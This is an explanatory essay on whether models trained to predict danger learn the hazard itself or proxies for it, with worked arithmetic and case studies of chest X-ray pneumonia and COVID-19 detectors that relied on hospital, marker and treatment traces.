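# Do models trained to predict danger learn the hazard or its proxies?

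## Hazards, proxies and what it means for a model to learn one

A danger predictor is a machine-learning model that outputs a warning score, which should be high when something is going wrong or soon will, and low otherwise. Hospitals use such models to identify patients who may be seriously ill, websites use them to filter abuse, and robotics researchers use them to stop a machine before it falls. Developers train a neural network on many past cases, each labeled dangerous or safe, and adjust it until its outputs match the labels. Training only measures agreement with the labels, so if a harmless feature accompanied the danger in those cases, the network can score well by detecting that feature, and its output may depend little or not at all on the danger itself.

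Danger predictors come in three main kinds. A safety critic estimates how likely an agent is to fail later, given its current state and next action. For a walking robot, the critic estimates the probability that the next step leads to a fall, and the control software rejects steps for which that probability is too high. A harm classifier labels text, images or requests as harmful or harmless, as the comment filter on a news site does. A cost predictor estimates the penalty attached to a state, action or response. For example, the designer of a robot vacuum cleaner might assign one penalty point for each collision with furniture and train a network to predict the total.

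The safety critic shows how little the label tells the network. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained critics for a navigation task, a four-legged robot and a five-fingered robot hand. Their only label was an incident indicator I(s), equal to 1 if the state s is a failure (the robot has fallen, the hand has dropped its object) and 0 if not. The critic's estimate Q for a state s and action a satisfies

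Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, E is the average over what might happen next, and γ is a discount a little below 1. If failure has already happened, the value is 1. Otherwise it is the next step's estimate, marked down slightly, so that with γ = 0.9 a certain fall ten steps away scores about 0.35. Nothing in the equation mentions balance or grip. Any feature of the state that reliably comes before a fall will serve.

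### Scores, thresholds and probes

A neural network works in stages, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. The lists in the middle are the network's representation of the input. The last stage, the output layer, typically computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the final representation and converts it into a score. Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers in between, so researchers study what they contain by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the original case from the representation. They keep the network unchanged while training the probe. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the representation contains the property in a form that a simple classifier can detect.

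Researchers mostly report two measures of success, AUC (area under the curve) and accuracy. AUC is the chance that a random dangerous case scores above a random safe one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a hospital or website that acts on them also needs a threshold above which a score counts as a warning. Accuracy is the share of cases that land on the correct side of that threshold. A useless model can score high on accuracy when danger is rare. If one case in a hundred is dangerous, a model that labels every case safe is 99% accurate. The same threshold can also give very different results on different datasets. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) cites a detector of abnormal chest X-rays whose specificity,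 the share of normal X-rays it correctly passed, ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five datasets at one fixed threshold.

### How a proxy comes to accompany a hazard

The hazard is the state or content that causes the harm, such as a collapsed lung, an overheated pan or a request for help with violence. A proxy is a feature that accompanied the hazard in the training data but does not cause the harm. The proxy and the harm occur together because something else links the proxy to the hazard.

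A proxy and a hazard can share a cause. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight. The moon's phase governs both, so one can help to predict the other, although moonlight doesn't move the water. A proxy can also be an effect of the hazard, as smoke is of fire when the harm in question is a house burning down (smoke also does damage of its own). Other proxies come from the way people collect data. Kelly and colleagues mention a model that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph had a ruler in it, presumably because doctors measure the lesions that worry them. In a better-known case, chest X-ray models recognised the hospital, and so its usual rate of pneumonia.

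We can tell a hazard from a proxy by imagining that one changes while everything else stays the same. Cropping the ruler out of the photograph leaves the patient as ill as before, but removing the tumour removes the danger even if the ruler stays. Training data seldom contain such experiments. Bell and Wang point out that a model usually learns from a static snapshot of the world, in which the ruler and the tumour occur together.

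### A proxy that is right 95% of the time

Suppose a proxy is present in 95% of the dangerous training cases and 5% of the safe ones, with equal numbers of each. A model that warns when, and only when, the proxy is present has an accuracy of 95% and an AUC of 0.95. The model is then used in a place where the link between proxy and hazard is different. Any change between training data and later data is called a distribution shift, and a change in this link is the kind that matters here. Accuracy falls to 50% if the proxy is now equally common in dangerous and safe cases, and to 5% if the link reverses, so that the proxy is present in 5% of dangerous cases and 95% of safe ones.

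For comparison, take a second model that reads the hazard itself, imperfectly, and gets 90% of both dangerous and safe cases right everywhere.

| Data | Proxy present in dangerous cases | Proxy present in safe cases | Accuracy from reading the proxy | Accuracy from reading the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, and test data from the same source | 95% | 5% | 95% | 90% |
| Link gone | 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
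| Link reversed | 5% | 95% | 5% | 90% |

Ordinary testing covers only the top row. Developers set aside a random part of their data for testing and train on the rest. Both parts come from the same source, so the proxy accompanies the hazard as reliably in the test data as in the training data, and the model that relies on the proxy scores higher.

Giving a single model both cues does not help much. If the cues err independently, a present proxy favours danger by 19 to 1 (95% against 5%) and a missing sign of the hazard favours safety by 9 to 1, so together they give odds of 19 to 9 for danger. When the proxy is absent and the sign of the hazard is present, the odds are 19 to 9 for safety. The most accurate rule on the training data therefore follows the proxy whenever the cues disagree, and makes the same decisions as a model that uses the proxy alone.

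Learning a proxy instead of the hazard is usually called shortcut learning, a term from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. For a danger predictor, that means a rule that relies on a proxy and fails when the proxy no longer tracks the hazard. To demonstrate shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the objects moved, because it had learned location. Using shape or counting white pixels would also have worked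 on the training set, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the data marked which rule was intended.

Geirhos and colleagues gave an old problem a new name. Earlier names include dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. They also retell a story about rats that surprised researchers by seeming to tell colours apart in a maze, despite their poor colour vision, when they were actually smelling the paint.

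Photographs give a less extreme version of the arithmetic. The Waterbirds benchmark shows land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds, and *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes the mismatched pairs as less frequent. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) reports that ordinary training reached 97.3% average accuracy on this benchmark but 63.2% in the worst group, water birds on land. The corresponding figures were 95.6% and 47.2% on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces used to train models to classify hair colour. Bell and Wang note that 95% of the blond people in CelebA are women. A network that used only the background would misclassify almost every water bird on land, so the 63.2% accuracy on Waterbirds means that the bird itself had some influence, and real shortcuts are often partial in this way.

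The way training proceeds partly explains this. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), once a model uses the proxy to fit most examples confidently, those examples do little to change it further, and it overfits to the few where the proxy misleads. In the 95% example, that leaves only one case in twenty from which the network can learn about the hazard.

### Encoded and used

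Since models with such different internal workings can produce a high score, three questions need separate answers. Is the hazard encoded, meaning that a probe can read it from the representation? Is the proxy encoded? Which of them does the output use, meaning that changing it changes the score? A skin-cancer model could encode both the tumour and the ruler while its output layer puts nearly all the weight on the ruler. A probe for tumours would succeed on that model, but this would not prove that the model warns about tumours.

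In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto to distinguish carrying information from using it. The map carries information about the city's streets and about what ink the printing factory had in stock. Someone crossing the city with the map uses the information about the streets but not the information about the ink. Yetman concludes that the map does not represent the ink, no matter how much a chemist could learn about the ink from it.

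Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. In the 95% example, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a case is dangerous, and knowing the proxy removes 0.71 bits of it. After the link reverses, the proxy still removes 0.71 bits, because its absence from 95% of dangerous cases is as informative as its presence in them was. A new classifier trained on the reversed data could therefore predict danger from the proxy as well as before. The old model still treats the proxy's presence as a sign of danger, so it is wrong 95% of the time. The mutual information between a proxy and danger therefore doesn't determine how well a given model predicts danger, even when the model uses only that proxy.

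Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that networks can easily encode information that doesn't help with their task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in other sentences with roughly 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was hardly any higher for networks trained on mixed tenses. For one network design, the probe scored 82.9% after mixed-tense training and 82.8% after past-tense training.

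Much of the surplus came from the word vectors, ready-made lists of numbers for each word, that Ravichander and colleagues had loaded into the networks at the start. When they began with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63%. Those networks were small by present standards. Developers now build many harm classifiers on large pretrained language models, which bring in far more information than word vectors do, so a probe would very likely find the hazard somewhere inside. To show that the output depends on the hazard, researchers need to intervene, for example by deleting the property from the representation and measuring the effect on the task, as in *Amnesic Probing* (2020).

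### Labels that stand in for harm

So far we have assumed that the label records the harm. Often the label records something more convenient, and a model can then predict the label very well but still miss the danger.

The best-documented example is a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but it was trained to predict health-care cost. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients because of unequal access to care, so the program gave Black patients lower scores than their illnesses warranted. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. When the researchers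 simulated a program without this gap, the Black share of automatic enrolments rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Cost had looked like an effective substitute for health by some measures of accuracy, and testing the program against cost could not have exposed the fault. The researchers found it because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results.

Machine-learning researchers also commonly call a label like cost a proxy. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) notes that the word could cover all measurement, since no measurement is identical to the thing of interest, but that this would hide what is special about labels that differ in kind from their target. It is clearer to keep "proxy" for features of the input and to call such a label a stand-in. The two problems also need different remedies, since breaking the link between ruler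 and tumour in the data helps with a proxy but doesn't correct a label that was wrong from the start.

Criminal justice has a similar problem, because courts want to know who will reoffend but the records show who was rearrested. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) derives conditions under which leaving an input out of a model trained on the proxy, rearrest, is guaranteed to improve its predictions of the true outcome. For example, how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood predicts arrests well. If it has little to do with offending, relying on it improves a model's predictions of rearrest but can worsen its predictions of reoffending.

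A stand-in label can also introduce proxies. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which colon-cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. None is relevant to stroke, but they mark people who use a lot of health care. A plausible explanation is that the label was a stroke in the medical records, and people who see doctors often are more likely to have their strokes recorded. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, warn that health data measure both the inputs and the outcome imperfectly.

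Other danger predictors have the same weakness to varying degrees. The incident indicator for a walking robot records a fall whether or not anything broke, which seems close enough to the harm for most purposes. The label on an abusive comment is further from the harm, because it usually records what a paid rater thought of the comment.

### When reliance on a proxy becomes a fault

It is fair to object that a proxy can be perfectly good evidence. A fire brigade that turns out for smoke is making no mistake. Doctors use proxies too: yellowed fingers suggest a heavy smoker, and a heavy smoker with a cough probably ought to have an X-ray, although the stains never hurt anyone. Bell and Wang make the general point with their moonlight example, where a correlation that is not causal still reflects a stable fact of nature and might predict the tides reasonably well. (Only up to a point. The largest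 tides come at new moon as well as full moon, so a flood alarm that relied on bright nights would miss about half of them.)

Researchers do not agree on what makes such reliance wrong. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found a causal definition in only 12. The most common objection, found in 126 papers, was that the correlation does not hold on new data. Other objections were that the feature is irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that using it does social or ethical harm (80), and that a human would not use it (53). Some papers included several of these. The last objection looks weakest for danger predictors, since a model that found a sign of cancer unknown to any doctor would be welcome. Failure on new data matters most, because it directly causes missed dangers and false alarms.

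*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) states the condition for that failure exactly. Let y be the true outcome and h the model's prediction, and let h̄ be the same prediction averaged over the values of the proxy, so that the proxy no longer affects it. Suppose that where people use the model, the proxy adds nothing about the expected outcome once the genuine features are known. Then

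E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²]

The left side is the model's average squared error. The last term is the part of the output that moves with the proxy. It is a square, so it can never reduce the error. In the 95% example, if the link is gone and the proxy is present in half of all cases, the proxy-reading model has a squared error of 0.5. A model that always answered 0.5 would have an error of 0.25, so relying on the proxy adds the other 0.25.

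The equation holds only if the proxy adds no information beyond the other features. If it does add information, ignoring it may make predictions worse. Stained fingers are useful evidence of a tumour before the X-ray but add little afterwards, because the X-ray is more direct evidence. A doctor who sees a clear X-ray therefore drops much of the suspicion, while a model that has learned the shortcut still predicts danger. Relying on a proxy becomes a fault when the output follows the proxy in cases where the proxy and the hazard disagree, and such cases arise where someone is depending on the warning.

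Learning a proxy can also be a fault even if the proxy's link to the hazard never breaks. In a clinic where doctors measure every lesion that looks suspicious, a ruler in the photograph may be a dependable sign of cancer for as long as the clinic exists. But it is useless as a warning, because the doctor who put the ruler there was already worried about the lesion.

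## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital

A hospital can be a proxy, much as a ruler can. Its scanners, software and staff leave traces on every X-ray, and if its patients have far more pneumonia than patients elsewhere, those traces predict pneumonia. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found this in networks that screened chest X-rays. As far as they knew, nobody had yet tested whether such networks kept their accuracy at hospitals that supplied no training data.

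Zech and colleagues gathered 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. They attributed the high rate at Mount Sinai to differences in patients and labelling. Most of its images came from portable scanners, which staff wheel to inpatients too unstable to travel, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels also differed because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images from radiology reports counted an image as positive even if the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

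### A pooled model that beat both of its parts

The researchers trained copies of a standard image-recognition network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on the two together. They set aside a fifth of the patients at each of those hospitals for testing, and reserved the Indiana images as an external test. The table gives the AUCs.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
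|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

A developer would ordinarily publish the model's score of 0.931 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH patients. In Indiana the same model scored 0.815. More strangely, it did worse on each of the two original groups separately than on both combined, scoring only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 on the NIH patients. Those scores were about the same as those of the models trained on one hospital.

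This can happen because AUC compares random pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without, and in the mixed test set the two usually come from different hospitals. A model can rank most of these pairs correctly by recognising the hospital.

### How far the hospital alone goes

Suppose a rule ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one. Let p be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and n the share of images without pneumonia that come from there. Now draw one image of each kind. The rule ranks the pair correctly if the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, which has probability p(1 − n). If both come from the same hospital the scores tie, and a tie counts as half. Adding these up gives

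AUC = p(1 − n) + ½[pn + (1 − p)(1 − n)] = ½ + (p − n)/2

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for using any two-valued label as a score. Mount Sinai had 14,515 pneumonia images and NIH had 1,353, so p, Mount Sinai's share of the pneumonia images, is 0.915. Mount Sinai had 27,881 of the 138,648 images without pneumonia, so n, its share of those, is 0.201. The AUC is therefore about 0.857. Zech and colleagues applied such a rule, which uses no information about the lungs, to their test patients and got an AUC of 0.861.

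A pooled AUC is a weighted average over pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without, from the same hospital or from different ones. In the full dataset, 73% of pairs combine a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. If the pooled model had kept its actual AUCs within each hospital (0.805 and 0.733) and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, its pooled AUC would have been about 0.93, almost exactly what it scored.

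This match doesn't prove that the model worked that way, because Mount Sinai's patients were sicker in other respects too. For example, fluid around the lungs was present in 46.1% of its images and 11.9% of NIH's. The model trained only at Mount Sinai could not have learned that the two hospitals differed, yet it scored 0.862 on the pooled test, higher than at either hospital separately. Some of the advantage on mixed pairs can therefore arise without a learned link between hospital and pneumonia. The pooled model's higher score of 0.931 is harder to explain without such a link, because that model was hardly any better within either hospital.

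Zech and colleagues set the threshold for each test set so that the model caught 95% of pneumonia cases. At these thresholds, the pooled model correctly cleared 70.6% of the images without pneumonia in the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test set, but only 45.1% at Mount Sinai alone, 23.4% at NIH and 23.0% in Indiana. A hospital using the model would not have seen the 70.6% figure, because no hospital's patients are a mixture of Mount Sinai's and NIH's.

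### Recognising the hospital, and the ward

The researchers trained another network to test whether an X-ray reveals which hospital it came from. The network was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images, both above 99.9%, and for 95.6% of the Indiana images. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suspected that the network was detecting subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

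Training at a single hospital does not necessarily avoid the problem. A network identified whether portable X-rays at Mount Sinai came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers later learned that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

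### Changing only the gap between hospitals

Although a network could name the hospital, the pneumonia models may not have used that information. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues built five artificial training cohorts. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5% and equal rates in men and women. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The middle column of the table gives the result of the formula above for each cohort, and the last two columns give the networks' AUCs.

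| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | Network's AUC on new patients from both hospitals | Network's AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals' pneumonia rates were equal, knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the network did about as well in Indiana as on the internal test. As the gap between the rates widened in either direction, the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell. A developer who chose among the five networks by internal score would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana. This experiment is the study's best evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia, because the researchers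 changed how useful the proxy was and the networks' performance changed with it.

The fall in the Indiana scores is less certain than it looks in the table. Only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the 95% confidence intervals for the lowest score (0.552 to 0.730) and the highest (0.645 to 0.819) overlap. The paper's significance tests compared each network's internal score with its own Indiana score, and the difference was significant for all four unequal cohorts but not for the equal one.

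The networks trained only at NIH or only at Mount Sinai did significantly worse at each other's hospital, but neither did significantly worse in Indiana (P = 0.58 and P = 0.27). In all, internal performance was significantly better than external performance in three of five comparisons. The pooled model had the highest Indiana score of the three ordinary models, so pooling had not obviously harmed patients elsewhere, but its internal score greatly overstated how well it could read lungs. Zech and colleagues acknowledged that, without more detail about the patients, they could not fully determine which differences between the hospitals explained the results.

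### COVID-19 detectors and the near-worst case

In 2020 many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Images of infected patients were scarce, so they often took their positive cases from one collection and their negative cases from another. This makes p = 1 and n = 0 in the formula above, so a rule that recognises the collection has a perfect AUC.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a detector of this kind. The 408 positive images, from 262 patients, came from an online repository of X-rays gathered from figures in scientific papers and other web sources. The negatives were the NIH images, which date from before the pandemic. The detector did very well on new images from the same two collections but lost half its performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

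They then reversed the direction and trained on the Spanish images. They expected a smaller drop because the positives and negatives came from the same region and the same research team had published both. The drop was again large. But the negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, and the two sets dated from different periods.

A model's performance can drop at a new hospital for reasons other than reliance on proxies, and DeGrave and colleagues tested some of them. Simpler networks lost as much performance, so the size of the network did not explain the drop. The task itself might also have changed, because an image in a scientific paper probably shows clear signs of COVID-19, whereas a patient with a positive laboratory test may have normal-looking lungs. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had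 noted signs of the disease.

Saliency maps highlight the pixels that most influence a network's output. The maps made for the COVID-19 detectors sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, and arrows that appeared only in the repository of published figures. Radiologists don't routinely use any of these to assess COVID-19.

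The researchers also trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the haziness of the lungs, a real sign of COVID-19, but it also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. Both the hazard and its proxies were therefore available to the detectors. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, each image's score shifted towards the class its new marker came from.

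Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found an even larger drop, although they had cropped their images to the area around the lungs to remove dates, letters and arrows. They trained a network to distinguish COVID-19 in images from a German hospital from other pneumonia in the NIH images. Its AUC was 1.00 on new images from those sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, which would be expected if some proxy accompanied COVID-19 in the training data but other pneumonia in the new data. The perfect score was also suspicious, because probably no one could separate the two diseases perfectly from the lungs alone. Ben Ahmed and colleagues compare the network to a radiologist who sorts the images by year, since any X-ray from before 2020 must be negative.

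When they took both classes from the Valencia region, the AUC was 0.96 on the training sources and 0.63 elsewhere. Using more similar sources had slightly lowered the score on the training sources and considerably raised the score elsewhere, though it was still poor. They also pointed out a cruder proxy in many earlier studies, which had used X-rays of children aged one to five as the cases without COVID-19. The patients with COVID-19 were over 40 on average, so a network could do well by measuring the size of the rib cage.

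### What an outside hospital can miss

These studies give a strong reason for external validation, which means testing a model on data from places that supplied none of its training data. A model that relies on a proxy found only in its training hospitals should score lower on this test.

But some proxies exist in many hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, about as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a detector that relies partly on sex will keep the performance it gains from doing so. The differences in patient positioning that their detectors used also carried over from one pair of collections to the other. Half of the detectors' performance had disappeared at the new hospitals, and some of the remainder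 probably came from shared proxies, so they concluded that only a minority of the original performance came from signs of COVID-19.

Ben Ahmed and colleagues suspected the same thing in their own results. On COVID-19 images from Arkansas, which neither model had trained on, the model trained with Spanish positives was right 88% of the time and the one trained with German positives 68%. This could mean that the first model had learned more about the disease from the Spanish data, or that the Spanish and Arkansas images shared a proxy.

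Medical routines can create even more widespread proxies. Zech and colleagues warned that a model might learn to associate portable scanners with pneumonia, or chest drains with the collapsed lungs they treat, and then perform well in tests at any hospital with the same routines. External validation can therefore reveal a shortcut, but it can't reliably rule one out.

### Contrast and sharpness

Markers and arrows are visible, so developers can crop them out. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) studied contrast and sharpness, two proxies that affect the whole image. Both depend on the scanner, its settings and the manufacturer's software, so they vary from hospital to hospital. They are hard to remove because disease also appears in an X-ray as differences in contrast and texture.

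The researchers designed a way to find these proxies in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. They divided 46,894 normal chest X-rays at random into two halves, altered the contrast of one half, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. None of the images showed disease, so the network could succeed only by detecting contrast. They made a second detector for sharpness in the same way. They then checked both detectors on COVID-19 data. Each had to score close to 0.5 where positives and negatives came from the same hospitals and months, and close to 1 after the researchers had altered one of the two classes.

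The next test used real datasets. On COVIDx, a popular public collection, the sharpness detector separated COVID-19 images from the others with an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detector with 0.81, although neither had been trained to recognise COVID-19. On three datasets that medical professionals had assembled, their AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

Zhang and colleagues also compared two diagnostic models. The one trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on test images from COVIDx and between 0.57 and 0.61 on the three other datasets. The one trained on images from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group that supplied both positives and negatives from the same period, scored 0.78 on Henry Ford test images and between 0.75 and 0.79 on other datasets. The Henry Ford model was far more useful, despite its lower internal score. The comparison shows how much the choice of patients can matter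 when the training sets are of similar size, but it doesn't isolate the effect of contrast and sharpness, since COVIDx may well contain other proxies.

The contrast detector separated computer-generated X-rays from real normal ones almost perfectly, even though they looked realistic. A developer who added generated images to only one class could therefore create a new shortcut.

### Current foundation models

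Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network that has learned general features from a huge collection of images. They then train a small classifier on its representation or adjust the whole network to the task. One might expect the resulting model to rely more on anatomy than on the quirks of one hospital's images.

The quirks are still in the data. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a conventional network to identify which of four large public datasets an image came from. Much of the field relies on these datasets. The network's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.993 out of a maximum of 1.

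Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, used the same four datasets and removed more and more of each picture. Their best network still scored 99% with everything but the lungs, heart and neighbouring vessels blacked out. Cutting the cropped images into patches and shuffling them reduced the score only to 98%. Shuffling the individual pixels destroys all anatomy and text and leaves only the mix of grey levels, but the network still scored 63%, compared with 25% for guessing. These results suggest that the network used brightness and texture, which is consistent with the findings on contrast and sharpness.

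The representations that foundation models compute also contain information about an X-ray's source. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction* (Bouaziz and Chebouba, 2026) trained a small network on unlabelled X-rays from two hospitals, using a method common for foundation models. A probe identified an image's hospital from the network's representation with 98.9% accuracy. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur, 2026) reported a similar result for models that learn from X-rays paired with reports, but it lacked verified hospital labels and used the way the files were organised as a substitute.

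Larger public models provide indirect evidence. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 of them, including Google's MedGemma and the chest X-ray model RAD-DINO. For each image, the researchers identified the other images that each model placed closest to it, then measured the overlap between pairs of models. On chest X-rays, two models shared fewer than one in ten of these closest images, and the overlap depended more on the source dataset and the angle of the X-ray than on what was wrong with the patient.

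Removing the source from a representation is difficult. Bouaziz and Chebouba added a training penalty that reduced the probe's accuracy at identifying the source to 85%, still far above the 50% expected from guessing, and pneumonia detection did not reliably improve. (Their main outside test set was weak because it consists of re-annotated images from the same NIH collection that supplied the training labels.) Bouaziz and colleagues found that the method that removed the most source information also reduced accuracy the most. A general proof by He and colleagues shows that if an attribute and a diagnosis tend to occur together, removing every linear trace of the attribute from the data as a whole either destroys the linear signal for the diagnosis or leaves the attribute detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

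It is harder to say whether current models use an image's source when they make a diagnosis, and the evidence on their performance at outside hospitals is mixed. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven conventional networks on each of the four datasets and found that performance dropped sharply on the others. Their best network for images from a Boston hospital had an AUC of 0.893 there and 0.510 on images from Stanford. Many networks classified nearly every patient as ill when their thresholds were carried over unchanged. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) used the same Boston collection for training and the same Stanford collection for testing, and found a loss of only 2.3 to 2.7 points out of 100. Some of its models started from DINOv3, a recent general-purpose foundation model. Near-chance scores at a new hospital are therefore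 not inevitable, and much of the loss in the first study may be due to its smaller training sets and its choice of images and labels.

Neither result directly tests for the shortcut that Zech and colleagues found in their pooled model. A classifier trained on one hospital's images cannot learn that another hospital has more pneumonia, however clearly the foundation model encodes the difference between the two hospitals' images. The risk arises when developers pool images from hospitals with different disease rates, as they often do to get more data. Researchers could test for the shortcut directly by building a classifier from a current foundation model and setting the pneumonia rate at each hospital in the training data.

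## Medical models that learned traces of treatment

Hospitals leave marks on the X-rays of sick and healthy patients alike, but treatment leaves traces mostly on patients whose illness has already been found. For example, surgeons draw on the skin around a mole they plan to remove, and doctors put a tube into the chest of a patient with a collapsed lung. Models that predict danger are then trained on images and records that show both the danger and the response to it. A model can score well on such data by detecting the response, but it will then be least reliable for patients who haven't received one yet.

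### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a plastic tube through the chest wall that lets the air out. A pneumothorax can be fatal if untreated but is usually harmless once treated, so a useful detector has to find the ones without drains.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, tested a network that Zech had trained on the NIH X-rays to reproduce a well-known detector. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. After he labelled the test images for drains, the researchers calculated an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with drains, and 0.77 for those without, which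 were the most important to detect.

The overall figure concealed this because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had drains. If researchers compare each group with the same patients without pneumothorax, the overall AUC is the average of the groups' AUCs, weighted by size. With four drained cases to every undrained one, a model that scored 0.94 with drains and merely guessed without them would still get 0.85 overall. (By the same rule, the published figures should give an overall AUC of about 0.91, so either the share of drains or the comparison patients must have differed somewhere in the study.)

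The paper also reports that the model's positive findings were right 90% of the time in patients with drains and 60% in those without. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because the share of positive findings that are right depends on how common the condition is in each group. It would probably be higher among patients with drains even for a model that used only the lung's appearance.

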